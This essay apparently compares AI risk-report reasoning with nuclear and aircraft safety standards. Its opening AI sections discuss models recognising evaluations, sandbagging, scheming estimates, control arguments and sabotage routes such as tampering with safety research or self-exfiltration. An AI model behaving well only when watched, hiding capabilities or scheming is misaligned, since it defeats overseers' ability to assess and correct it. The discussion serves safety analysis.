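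Anthropic's own audits support the same conclusion. Anthropic examined the internal workings of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, during behavioural tests. In 43% of the records, an AI judge linked the model's awareness of being tested to a particular choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it improved or worsened it.

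A model can also behave worse because it wrongly believes it is being tested. In the break-ins that Anthropic investigated in September, the models had been told that real companies' systems were a simulation. A model that behaves well only when it thinks the consequences are real may do serious damage if it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A developer in that position has no favourable estimate to rely on, but can still make an inability or control argument, because neither assumes that the model will behave well. Both do depend on the model having shown its full abilities, so the developer still has to rule out sandbagging.

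### Who has to prove what

A pessimistic assumption also helps a regulator who does not fully trust the developer. Suppose a rule allowed a company to release any model it judged less than 1% likely to have hidden hostile aims. The company would choose the tests and decide how much weight to give them, and it would lose money if its estimate came out at 2%. If the rule required every company to assume its model was hostile, there would be no estimate to bias. A company could still test its model's abilities half-heartedly, but an outside team with access to the model could expose this by getting the model to do something the company had said it could not do.

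The rule can also be short. Clymer and colleagues give the reasoning behind one of Anthropic's early standards, which is roughly that a model is probably safe if it cannot copy itself and survive on the internet, or if the company keeps it from being stolen and monitors it well enough. This rule doesn't refer to the model's goals, and an inspector could examine each part separately. The capability thresholds in company policies work similarly.

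Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as starting from the assumption that a system is unsafe unless someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Uncertainty therefore counts against the developer, which usually has the best access to the evidence. This gives the developer a reason to gather that evidence, when it could otherwise benefit from not looking for it.

Schneier's complaint about having to prove a nightmare impossible applies less here, because the developer only has to show that the risk is below a stated limit. But nobody could currently show that an advanced model meets a limit as low as one in ten million per year. A regulator who required that limit would in effect be banning the model, and should say so.

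Putting the burden of proof on developers also means that they write the safety argument and may leave out whatever does not fit it. Habli and colleagues mention that after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, a review warned that safety cases could become a paper exercise. They add that there is little robust evidence that safety cases make industries safer, and that people adopt them largely because they seem sensible. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts also write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous.

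### Measuring capability takes judgement too

The argument from evidence is weaker if capability is also hard to measure. Clymer and colleagues' tests depend on the testers thinking of the dangerous strategies and choosing suitable tasks to stand in for them. If the testers miss a strategy that users later find, the model could pass every test and still be dangerous.

There is already disagreement about how well models can speed up AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the threshold at which its policy calls for an early warning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that judgement with extensive access to the company's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already passed the threshold.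 In an earlier review, METR had cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of survey Anthropic was using.

Good tests can also stop being useful. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability had become saturated, meaning models score so near the top that the tests no longer show how capable the models are. Developers then have to rely more on opinion, which the argument was supposed to avoid.

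Habli and colleagues object to studying a model's capabilities apart from the setting in which people will use it. A model that explains how to make a weapon causes harm only if someone hostile has the materials to follow the instructions. A developer can assume that such people exist, but this adds another conservative assumption, and someone has to judge how well equipped those people are.

These objections show that capability is harder to measure than it first appears, but measuring it still has a clear advantage over measuring disposition. When METR and Anthropic disagree about what a model can do, they can test it on harder tasks. If they disagreed about whether a model that always behaves well is secretly hostile, more good behaviour might not change either side's mind.

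### Can anyone rule out scheming?

A scheming model has its own aims, hides them and plots against its developers. In *How will we update about scheming?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimated about a 25% chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be scheming. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) had also estimated about 25%, for models that are sophisticated enough to scheme and that developers train with standard methods to pursue goals. Both figures are personal judgements, and their agreement is weak evidence because the two men work in the same small field.

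Greenblatt also considered how far good evidence could lower his estimate of 25%. He could imagine going down to about 3% if a model's design, experiments on similar models and the model's own behaviour all looked quite favourable, though he gave this only about a 15% chance of happening. That drop would require evidence about eleven times as likely to come from an honest model as from a scheming one. If an honest model would always pass a test, and a scheming one would recognise and pass it nine times out of ten, a pass is only 1.1 times as likely from the honest model. Reaching 3% would then take passes on about 23 independent tests, but the results would probably not be independent, because a model that recognised one test would be likely to recognise most of the others.

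Even a 3% risk would be too high for what Greenblatt calls a high-assurance safety case, a detailed argument, which outsiders can check, that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. The total risk over the company's lifetime would have to be perhaps less than 0.25%, so the company would have to cut the remaining 3% by a factor of about twelve. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that safeguards could not provide even a tenfold reduction without being too burdensome. The company would also have to protect its models from theft by the most capable governments, which he doubted any company could do within four years.

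He concluded that if a company built and used AI better than top human experts within four years, it would have less than a 20% chance of making such a case. He expected companies to go ahead anyway, because a pause long enough to meet the standard would leave them unable to compete. He thought a company notably more responsible than its rivals often should go ahead, since it could use its models to reduce the risks that others were creating. Tests designed for a safety case would achieve little if nobody acted on a bad result. He preferred work that could produce clear evidence of danger or show which safeguards help most.

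This is a serious objection to relying on the burden of proof. Developers can refuse the burden, and they may ignore a voluntary standard that nobody can meet. It is a weaker objection to the harsh premise itself, because a company that falls short of 0.25% can still use the premise to choose between safeguards. Greenblatt also notes that a model might have an 80% chance of being safe without anyone being able to show that it is. Someone making a private decision can act on the 80% estimate, but a regulator who has to defend a decision to the public may need the stricter standard.

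### What happened when Anthropic tried

In October 2025 Anthropic published its first attempt at an argument of this kind, about the danger that its deployed models would sabotage the work people gave them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR and a separate team inside Anthropic each checked the work and agreed that the risk was very low, but disputed some details.

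Samuel Bowman, who led the work, described it a month later in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025). His team had hoped to make three largely independent arguments: that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not want to, and that Anthropic would catch it if it tried. Three such arguments would be reassuring because an error in one would not invalidate the other two.

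None of the three arguments was strong enough alone. The inability argument was dubious because, without monitoring, the models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". Bowman was fairly convinced that the models had no lasting hidden hostility, but he could not rule out that something unusual in a conversation would occasionally make one behave badly. He also said that no leading company had all the monitoring systems that a compelling control argument would need.

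Anthropic's pilot report instead listed nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as a model tampering with safety research or stealing a copy of itself. For each one, it combined the available evidence about the model's abilities, its behaviour and the chance of detection. The report found this evidence much more reassuring about plans that would need long, reliable and well-hidden effort than about harm from a single action.

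The work took about six months and involved hundreds of people. Much of it was spent asking who would notice if a model did something strange, whom they would tell and how fast anyone would respond. This turned up practical problems, including an untracked weakness in file permissions that was relevant to two or three of the nine routes. Bowman called the result a risk report rather than a "safety case" because the latter suggests a rigour that other industries have built over decades and AI companies don't have.

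Anthropic has since published several more, and its conclusions have become less reassuring. In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it thought several parts of the argument were weak. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. By September the company had raised its rating from very low to low, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

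Outside checks have varied in depth. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and did not use it, but a regulator could hardly rely on a check that the developer could suppress.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) partly replaces the question of what a model wants with the question of what it can do. Its first claim is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight on purpose. If that is right, the absence of visible hostility is good evidence that the models have little hostility. But the claim becomes harder to defend as models get better at recognising tests, and Anthropic lists this as one of the report's limitations.

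The report also does not assume the worst about the models' motives. It calls severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment very unlikely, and says that if such misalignment did exist, Anthropic would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. The low overall rating therefore depends on a favourable estimate of the models' disposition, the quantity developers find hardest to measure. A reader who assumed that such misalignment exists would conclude from the same report that the safeguards might well fail.

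## Nuclear safety: from worst-case rules to estimates with stated uncertainty

Nuclear engineers have argued for more than fifty years about where to assume the worst and where to estimate. In the early 1970s they assumed the worst almost everywhere, because they had few experiments to rely on. They have since replaced many of those assumptions with realistic calculations and deliberately kept others. Their worst-case planning also led them to neglect a kind of accident that later happened.

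### Planning for a broken pipe

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, water at about 300°C carries heat away from the fuel. It stays liquid only because the plant keeps it at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. The largest pipes are about 70 or 80 centimetres across, and engineers design the plant on the assumption that one of them will instantly break in two, with water pouring out of both broken ends.

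Most of the water would turn to steam and leave the reactor in under a minute. The chain reaction would stop, because it needs the water, but the fuel would keep giving off heat as the fragments of split atoms decayed. A reactor that had been producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would still be producing about 200 a few seconds after shutdown, and about 30 a few hours later. The fuel sits in thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. Very hot zirconium reacts with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat, so the emergency pumps and tanks have to refill the reactor within minutes.

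Engineers call the broken pipe a design-basis accident, one that the plant's safety systems must handle without exceeding set limits. Hardly anyone expects it to happen, and no commercial reactor has ever had one of these pipes break. The IAEA's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2019 guide from the UN's nuclear agency, still recommends planning for such breaks because they represent a type of accident that a reactor has to withstand, unless a careful analysis of the risk supports leaving them out.

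The pipe break is a bounding case, because a system that can replace the water lost through the largest pipe should also replace the water lost through a smaller one. Analysts group milder events in the same way, with one representative sequence covering each group. In one of the IAEA's examples, the group "loss of main feedwater" can include the failure of one main feedwater pump, the failure of all of them and a break in the feedwater pipework.

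Analysts then assume that one piece of safety equipment fails as well. This is the single-failure criterion, and aircraft designers have a version of it too. If one pump is enough to cool the core, the plant needs at least two. In early instructions to applicants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said that the failure could also be an operator's mistake that moved an electrically operated valve to a harmful position. Damage from the accident itself does not count as the single failure. If the broken pipe whips round and wrecks a pump, the analyst has to treat that pump as lost and still assume a separate failure.

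The criterion needs no probabilities, so an inspector can check it from the plant's drawings. But it therefore treats a fault that happens once in a million attempts the same as one that happens once in fifty. It is also little help with failures that share a cause, such as when a maintenance team disables two pumps by fitting the wrong part to both.

### The rules of 1974

The US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted detailed rules for the pipe break in 1974, after long public hearings in which some of the government's own experts doubted that emergency cooling would work as claimed. The federal regulation 10 CFR 50.46, as NRC guidance summarises it, requires that the calculated temperature of the cladding not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), that the oxidation of the cladding and the hydrogen this produces stay within set limits, and that the core keep a shape that water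 can cool for as long as necessary.

An attachment called Appendix K told analysts how to do the calculation. It has about 40 required or acceptable features, by the NRC's count, and at first it was the only method the agency allowed. Several of the features are deliberately pessimistic:

| What the analyst must assume | Why this is on the safe side |
|---|---|
| The reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power | The instruments may read low |
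| Heat from fission products is 1.2 times the value in a draft standard of 1971, for a reactor that has run for ever | There is more heat to remove |
| Heat from heavier elements, such as plutonium, is at the level for the worst time in the fuel cycle | The fuel reaches its highest calculated temperature |
| Emergency water injected during the first rush of steam is lost | Refilling starts later |
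| Cladding that has dried out cannot become wet again during that first rush | The cladding stays hot for longer |

The first two assumptions alone raise the fission-product heat by about 22% (1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224). In the 3,000-megawatt reactor, the emergency system would have to handle about 245 megawatts in the first seconds instead of the standard's 200.

According to NRC's *Item C-4*, a summary of a later project on statistical methods, the authorities prescribed these conservative assumptions in Appendix K to allow for uncertainty in the data at the time. Nobody could break the main pipe of a full-sized reactor to see what would happen. A fixed multiplier of 1.2 was also easy to enforce, because an inspector only had to check that the analyst had used it. But the calculation produced a temperature nobody expected to see, and nobody could say how far it was from the likely one.

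An assumption written into a rule can also stay there after the uncertainty that justified it has shrunk. Appendix K in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, still contains the 1.2 multiplier and the 1971 draft standard, although physicists have since measured decay heat much more precisely. The NRC has considered replacing the draft with a 1994 standard.

### Why regulators allowed realistic models

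Over the next fourteen years, researchers did the experiments that the rule-makers had lacked. At LOFT, a small test reactor in Idaho, they let the coolant escape from a working nuclear core and found that the cladding soon became wet again and cooled. Appendix K did not let analysts assume this. NRC (1988) cited this growth in research as the reason for amending the rules.

Pessimistic assumptions about the pipe break had also begun to reduce safety in other emergencies. The rules assumed that the plant would lose outside electricity as the pipe broke, so the emergency diesel generators had to reach full speed within about ten seconds. Operators tested them by repeatedly starting them cold and fast. By 1984 the NRC had concluded that these tests were wearing the engines out, making them less reliable in the likelier emergencies, when they would have had more time to start.

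Since 1988 an operator has been able to use a realistic model instead of following Appendix K. An operator that does so must estimate the uncertainty in the results and show "a high level of probability", in the words of the current eCFR text, that the plant would stay within the limits. Under guidance issued in 1989, 95% was high enough.

The NRC later relaxed its 2% allowance on reactor power as well. Travers (1999), in *Proposed Rule*, had asked the commissioners to do this so that plants could make small, worthwhile increases in power. The allowance was for errors in measuring power, so an operator who installed a better flow meter and showed that the error was only 0.4% could reasonably ask to run the reactor at 1.6% higher power. On a plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity, that is 16 megawatts. The new rule gave operators a financial reason to measure power more accurately,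 which the old one had not.

The IAEA guide sets out four ways of doing an accident analysis, from the most pessimistic to the most realistic:

| Option | Computer model | Safety equipment available | Starting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conservative | Pessimistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic |
| 2. Combined | Realistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic |
| 3. Best estimate plus uncertainty | Realistic | Pessimistic | Realistic, with some at their most unfavourable |
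| 4. Realistic | Realistic | Realistic | Realistic |

Option 1 was common in the early days, but analysts rarely use it now, and the IAEA advises against it except where scientific knowledge is limited. One of its reasons is that pessimistic assumptions in different parts of a calculation can cancel each other out. For example, an analyst checking whether the containment, the strong building around the reactor, will hold should assume a high pressure inside it. But high pressure also helps emergency water flow back into the core, so an analyst checking whether the fuel will stay cool should assume a low pressure. Using the "conservative" high pressure in the second calculation would make the core look safer than it is.

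The IAEA's other reason is that pessimistic assumptions can mask important physical effects. If analysts assume that cladding cannot become wet again, they cannot use the model to learn when it does.

In Option 3 the analyst still assumes that safety equipment has failed, but does not set every other quantity to its worst value, because they are very unlikely to all be at their worst at once. The IAEA says analysts often mix Options 2 and 3, using realistic inputs where they have plenty of data and pessimistic ones where they have little. This seems a good rule for any field where knowledge is uneven, and it gives people a reason to collect data, because each good measurement lets them drop a pessimistic assumption.

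### Fifty-nine runs

An analyst who chooses Option 3 has to combine many separate uncertainties into one statement about temperature. Suppose the model has 20 uncertain inputs, such as decay heat and the rate at which water escapes. Trying every combination of just a high and a low value for each would take 2²⁰ runs, more than a million, and a single run can take hours or days.

A common solution is to run the model 59 times. For each run, the computer draws a random value for every uncertain input, with likelier values drawn more often. The analyst reports the highest temperature from the 59 runs and can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all possible runs would stay at or below it.

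Fifty-nine runs are enough because the highest result can be below the 95th percentile only if all 59 results are. Each run has a 95% chance of landing below it, and the runs are independent, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 58 runs it would be 5.1%, which is just too high. The mathematician Samuel Wilks published the underlying theory in 1941, and the 3/n rule mentioned earlier approximates the same calculation.

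The number of runs does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs, so a model with 200 of them still needs 59 runs. The analyst also does not have to know how the results are distributed. Being 95% confident of reaching the 99th percentile, rather than the 95th, takes 299 runs. For the 95th percentile, a statement that covers temperature, oxidation and hydrogen together usually takes 124.

The highest of 59 results can vary considerably between sets of runs, however. It has an even chance of being above the 98.8th percentile and a 45% chance of being above the 99th, so two teams using the same model could report quite different temperatures. Analysts can get a steadier result by running more cases. With 93 runs, for instance, they can make the same claim using the second-highest result.

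Because results vary between sets of runs, an analyst may also be tempted to run several sets and submit only the best. If exactly 5% of a plant's possible outcomes exceed 2,200°F, one set of 59 runs has a 4.8% chance of missing all of them and passing the plant. An analyst who secretly tried ten sets would have a 39% chance of getting at least one pass. Regulators therefore need analysts to fix the number of runs, and the random numbers the computer will use, before they start.

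The 95% also covers only the uncertainties that the analysts put into the model. If they leave out a physical effect, all 59 runs leave it out. For example, fuel that has spent a long time in a reactor can crumble when it overheats, and the pieces can escape through burst cladding. A bigger multiplier for decay heat would not have revealed this effect. When the NRC's commissioners allowed work on rules for more highly enriched fuel, they told staff to address the crumbling, according to NRC slides on the project.

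### Where engineers stopped assuming the worst

Even a "best estimate plus uncertainty" calculation assumes that a pipe breaks and equipment fails, although the pipe almost certainly will not break and the equipment would probably work. Engineers made the physics in these calculations realistic but kept the pessimistic assumptions about the accident itself. For other purposes, they try to make the scenario realistic too.

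In probabilistic safety analysis, analysts list the ways an accident could start, estimate how often each would happen, multiply each frequency by the chance that the safety systems fail, and add up the results. They use the totals to decide which weakness to fix first, so a bias in one part of the sum can lead them to spend money on the wrong weakness.

In an invented example, a plant has two emergency pumps, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. A realistic calculation shows that one pump can cope with a large break, so cooling fails only if both pumps fail. The chance of that is 0.01% if the failures are independent. Under pessimistic assumptions, the core appears to need both pumps, so cooling fails if either one does, which has a chance of about 2%. The pessimistic assumptions therefore make a large break look 200 times as dangerous. Managers who believed the 2% figure might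 spend money on a third pump that would be better spent on retraining operators.

The other purpose is planning for accidents beyond the design basis, including those in which the core melts. The IAEA calls the ones that designers consider "design extension conditions", and its guide treats realistic analysis as generally appropriate for them. These accidents already require several things to go wrong together, and if analysts also made pessimistic assumptions at each step, there would be no limit to the precautions needed. Operators also need to know what is likely to happen next. If their instructions assume that the core overheats twice as fast as it really would, they may stop trying to save it while they still have time.

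Designers can safely use a pessimistic figure when they only have to show that a plant passes a test. People comparing dangers or deciding what to do during an accident need the figure most likely to be right.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, an event that designers plan for at every plant of this type. Pressure rose in the reactor, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut.

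Water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically and could easily have kept up with the leak. But a gauge showed the water level rising in a tank connected to the top of the cooling circuit, because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into it. The operators had learned in training to avoid overfilling the circuit, so they cut the flow from the pumps, and about half of the core melted.

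President Carter appointed a commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In its report that October, the commission found that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes, but it blamed much more than the operators on duty. Regulators and companies had studied at great length what they saw as the worst equipment failure, the break of a huge pipe, and had come to feel that if they could control that, they need not worry much about lesser accidents.

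The commission also explained why the large break was a poor guide to the small one. A large break develops too fast for people to respond, so designers had automated the response. A small leak develops slowly, and the outcome depends on whether the operators understand what is happening. Analysts had treated the large break as the hardest accident, but it is hardest only for the pumps, which have to replace the most water. A small leak can be harder for the operators.

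The NRC had published a warning in 1975. The Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, was the first full probabilistic analysis of nuclear power plants. It estimated the chance of a large pipe break at about one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and of a small one at about one in 1,000. At those rates, the roughly 70 reactors in the United States in 1979 would have a large break about every 140 years and a small one about every 14. The study found that small leaks, ordinary upsets and human error contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than large breaks did.

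Critics said, with good reason, that the study overstated the certainty of its estimates. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The expert review that led to the withdrawal had also recommended that the agency pay more attention to small leaks and human error. The accident at Three Mile Island happened about two months later. In September 1977 a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had cut back the emergency pumps, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a warning about the incident, but it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

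The worst-case planning had still been useful. About ten hours into the accident, hydrogen from the damaged cladding burned inside the containment and caused a sharp rise in pressure. The designers had not been thinking about hydrogen, but they had made the building strong enough to hold the steam from a large pipe break, so it withstood the pressure and kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. The planning failed when people relied on it to decide which accidents to study.

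AI developers could make a similar mistake. If they design every safeguard against a brilliant, patient schemer, they may pay too little attention to a model that recklessly pursues its task, or to the employee who has to decide what an odd alert means. The break-ins that Anthropic investigated in 2026 began with a configuration error.

### Which accidents belong in the design basis?

The NRC is now reconsidering which accidents a plant must be designed to survive. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the agency to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, would define design-basis events and events beyond the design basis, and its guidance uses data-based thresholds to sort accidents between the two. The rule would also end the specific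 requirement to analyse a control rod shooting out of the core, and let applicants propose a different accident to analyse instead.

The agency expects the whole package, which covers many other matters, to save $1.86 billion. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule removes "unnecessary conservatism", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

NRC staff have worked on a rule that would set a "transition break size" for pipes. Analysts could use less pessimistic assumptions for breaks above that size because they are so unlikely. The Kemeny Commission's findings give this some support, since studying the least likely break takes time away from likelier accidents. But the containment at Three Mile Island is a reason for caution. Designers can't list every possible accident in advance, so relaxing an assumption about one may remove strength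 that would have helped in another.

Such changes can also take many years. According to NRC (2025), staff sent the commissioners a draft of new rules for emergency cooling and fuel cladding in March 2016, and the commissioners sent it back in April 2024.

### Radiation: a premise that nobody has proved

The best-known conservative assumption in the nuclear field is the linear no-threshold model (LNT), in which the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the radiation dose, all the way down to zero. Under this model, if 100 mSv adds half a percentage point to someone's chance of dying of cancer, then 1 mSv adds a hundredth of that, and no dose is completely safe.

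Direct evidence is lacking at low radiation doses because cancer is so common. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers even without extra radiation. To reliably detect an increase of half a percentage point, researchers would need to compare two groups of about 100,000 people each. The effect of 10 mSv would be one-tenth as large, so detecting it would take a hundred times as many people, or about ten million in each group. With groups that large, small differences in smoking or diet could easily hide or mimic the effect.

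When the NRC last overhauled its radiation rules in 1991, it said that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer, or whether the effect is proportional to the dose. It adopted the linear no-threshold (LNT) model "as a policy matter", since there was no convincing evidence of a threshold. This is acceptance in Bratman's sense, because the NRC relied on the model without claiming it was established. In 1977, the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, had already called the model a deliberately cautious assumption.

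It is less clear that LNT is cautious. Cells can repair damaged DNA, which suggests that small doses may do less harm than the model implies, and some people think small doses are beneficial. In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions based largely on that claimed benefit, for lack of compelling evidence. Other evidence supports LNT. In the 2023 results from INWORKS, a study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, deaths from solid cancers rose roughly in line with dose, with no sign of a gentler slope at low doses. The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis in which any threshold was judged unlikely to be above 10 mSv. On this evidence LNT may be close to a best estimate for the doses workers receive, and the dispute is mostly about much lower doses.

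Regulators have long combined LNT with the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Operators must stay under the legal limit, which is 50 mSv a year for workers, and then reduce doses further where reasonable. The same executive order told the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA, on the grounds that they "lack sound scientific basis", and to consider replacing them with fixed limits.

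The NRC answered in July 2026 with a proposed rule that keeps the linear model, because the agency found no alternative ready for use in regulation. The agency rejected a system based on a safe threshold because scientists have not established that one exists for cancer. But the rule would remove ALARA from the regulations. The agency argues that the word "reasonably" is no longer applied in practice, and that operators feel obliged to make any available reduction, whatever it costs.

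Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, describes what would replace it. Employers would still have to train workers who may receive more than 1 mSv a year and monitor those who may receive more than 5. Operators could reject further protection as too expensive, and the proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable limit on cost. (A person-rem is 10 mSv to one person, or 1 mSv to each of ten people.) At the 0.05 deaths per sievert used earlier, one person-rem causes 0.0005 deaths, so the limit is about $10.4 million per death avoided, close to the $10 million at which American policymakers value a life.

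The calculation shows that LNT never required operators to minimise doses regardless of cost. If harm is proportional to dose, each millisievert avoided is worth the same amount, and an operator should stop reducing doses when avoiding another millisievert costs more than that. The NRC says that many operators spend well above its own figure for that value. It could have kept ALARA and enforced the figure, but it concluded that a clarification would not change decades-old habits.

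Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) points out that the NRC confirmed the science behind LNT while proposing to loosen protections based on it. The criticism has some force. A worker who receives 40 mSv in a year is within the limit, but under LNT that dose carries about a 0.2% chance of a fatal cancer. If a cheap shield would halve the dose, an agency that accepts LNT should want the operator to install it. Whether the new system would ensure this depends on how strictly the NRC applies its graded duties. Nieh told reporters that the agency was only removing ambiguity and that the exposure standards for workers and the public would stay the same (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). But the proposal would let operators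 apply for higher public limits case by case.

The expected savings are small. In its draft analysis, the NRC estimates them at about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry, though it says it could not quantify every benefit. Supporters of the change may be counting on the unquantified benefits, such as faster approval of new designs.

In World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026), the World Nuclear Association accepts LNT as the best current basis for protection but notes that it is unproven. The association wants a practical cut-off below which regulators make no further effort. It complains that some rules on recycling slightly radioactive material hold doses to between a tenth and a hundredth of a level that regulators already call trivial, so companies have to bury material they could reuse.

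The US Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors, dropped ALARA in 2025 without a public consultation. The NRC gave the public 45 days to comment on its version of the change, and in July it expected to finish the rule within months. In mid-November 2026, Beyond Nuclear International's *Reframing radiation exposure as a “benefit”* (2026), an attack on the plan, still described it as a proposal.

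## Aircraft, buildings and real-time software

Nuclear engineers are cautious mainly in their choice of which accident to plan for. Structural engineers usually multiply a load by a safety factor, and flight-computer programmers allow extra time for computations. These methods are simple and have been used for decades, so AI developers might reasonably hope to borrow them.

### One and a half times the greatest expected load

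Under section 25.303 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010), an airliner's structure must withstand 1.5 times its limit load. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, define the limit load as the greatest load that engineers expect on the structure in its lifetime, across the whole fleet. If the limit load on a wing is 400 kilonewtons, the wing must withstand 600 without breaking.

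Zipay, Modlin and Larsen recount in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* that American designers in the early 1920s used a safety factor of about 2, with different rules for different types of aircraft. The US Army Air Corps adopted 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and made it a general design requirement in 1934. The main evidence for 1.5 was that aircraft with that implied factor were by then flying safely, and nobody had derived the number from a theory.

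The safety factor of 1.5 covers loads above the limit, the extra bending they cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analyst assumed. Zipay and colleagues say that many engineers wrongly expect it to also cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, weak material and misdrilled holes. Engineers have to deal with those separately. For example, when they design the most critical parts, they assume a metal strength that about 99% of samples would exceed, and then apply the safety factor as well.

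Aircraft occasionally meet loads above their design limit. In 1966 severe turbulence near Mount Fuji broke up a BOAC Boeing 707. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, and the people on board felt up to 5g. Designers of large airliners normally plan for a limit of 2.5g, which a safety factor of 1.5 raises to only 3.75g, but the aircraft held together and landed.

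A larger safety factor makes an aircraft heavier. Zipay and colleagues give a formula for the weight, based on aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950. They also give a simple model of the risk, which assumes that loads follow a bell curve around zero and that every structure is exactly as strong as the rule requires. The table applies both, with the limit load set at three standard deviations.

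| Factor | Weight of structure, compared with 1.5 | Chance that a load exceeds the strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10% lighter | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1.4 | 4% lighter | 1 in 75,000 |
| 1.5 | The same | 1 in 290,000 |
| 2.0 | 19% heavier | 1 in a billion |

The last column shows how sensitive the risk is to the factor, but real storms may not follow a bell curve so far from the average. NASA accepts a factor of 1.4 for spacecraft and compensates by controlling the loads. On launch day, for instance, engineers can update the flight software to reduce the forces during the climb.

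Some spacecraft engineers came to believe that a part with a safety factor of 2.0 did not need testing. Zipay and colleagues call this unacceptable, because a high safety factor cannot make up for a brittle material or an engineer's misunderstanding of which part carries the load.

### No single failure, however unlikely

Hydraulics, flight computers and other aircraft systems come under a different rule. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guide *System Design and Analysis* (2024) tells designers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability". No such failure may be catastrophic, which normally means that several people die and the aircraft is lost. Nuclear regulators have a similar criterion, but aviation also requires each catastrophic condition to be extremely improbable, which by convention means it occurs no more than about once in a billion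 flight hours.

British regulators worked out that figure for Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to faulty systems, which gave a target of one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe in at most 100 ways, and divided the target equally among them.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years would log 75 million hours. A catastrophic failure condition exactly at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour would have about a 7% chance of occurring in that fleet. If the aircraft design had 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the fleet could expect seven or eight catastrophic accidents. The FAA says the limits are not accident-rate goals, and that it keeps them because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable.

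The single-failure rule ignores probability, and nobody can show that a part is reliable enough to justify an exception. A part that failed once in a trillion hours would be safer than a pair that failed together once in a billion. But to be 95% confident that a part's failure rate is below even one in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, by the 3/n rule. The fleet above would take 1,000 years to log them.

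Suppose instead that the aircraft has two independent parts, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. Both would fail in the same one-hour flight about once in ten billion flights, and the fleet could confirm each part's failure rate in about five weeks. Designers who use two parts can therefore rely on two modest, testable claims about failure rates, plus a claim that the parts fail independently.

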